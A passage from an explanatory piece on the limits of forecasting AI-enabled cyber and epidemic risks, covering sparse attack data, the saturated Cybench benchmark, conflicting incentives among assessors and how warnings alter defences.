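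Smaller attacks are common enough to count, but attackers hide their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The databases that track software flaws don't usually record whether an attacker used AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies and found no public source with complete data. Measuring AI's effect will also get harder as its use spreads, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

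A forecast tied to a benchmark also becomes less useful once models score near the maximum, because the score can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark on which the best model solved 55% of the tasks in late 2025. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as saturated.

Security companies and AI developers can both gain from alarm, but a developer may prefer reassuring results when a regulator is deciding whether to block a release. Using AI models as simulated experts doesn't remove the problem of incentives, because the forecast then depends on the type of system being assessed.

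Warnings also change what people do. Most risk models treat defences as fixed, but a frightening forecast may lead hospitals to patch their software faster or governments to require DNA screening. If no epidemic follows, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was too high or the warning worked. Forecasters can make this easier by giving separate estimates with and without safeguards, as the 2025 epidemic study did. Others can then judge the estimate whose conditions came true.
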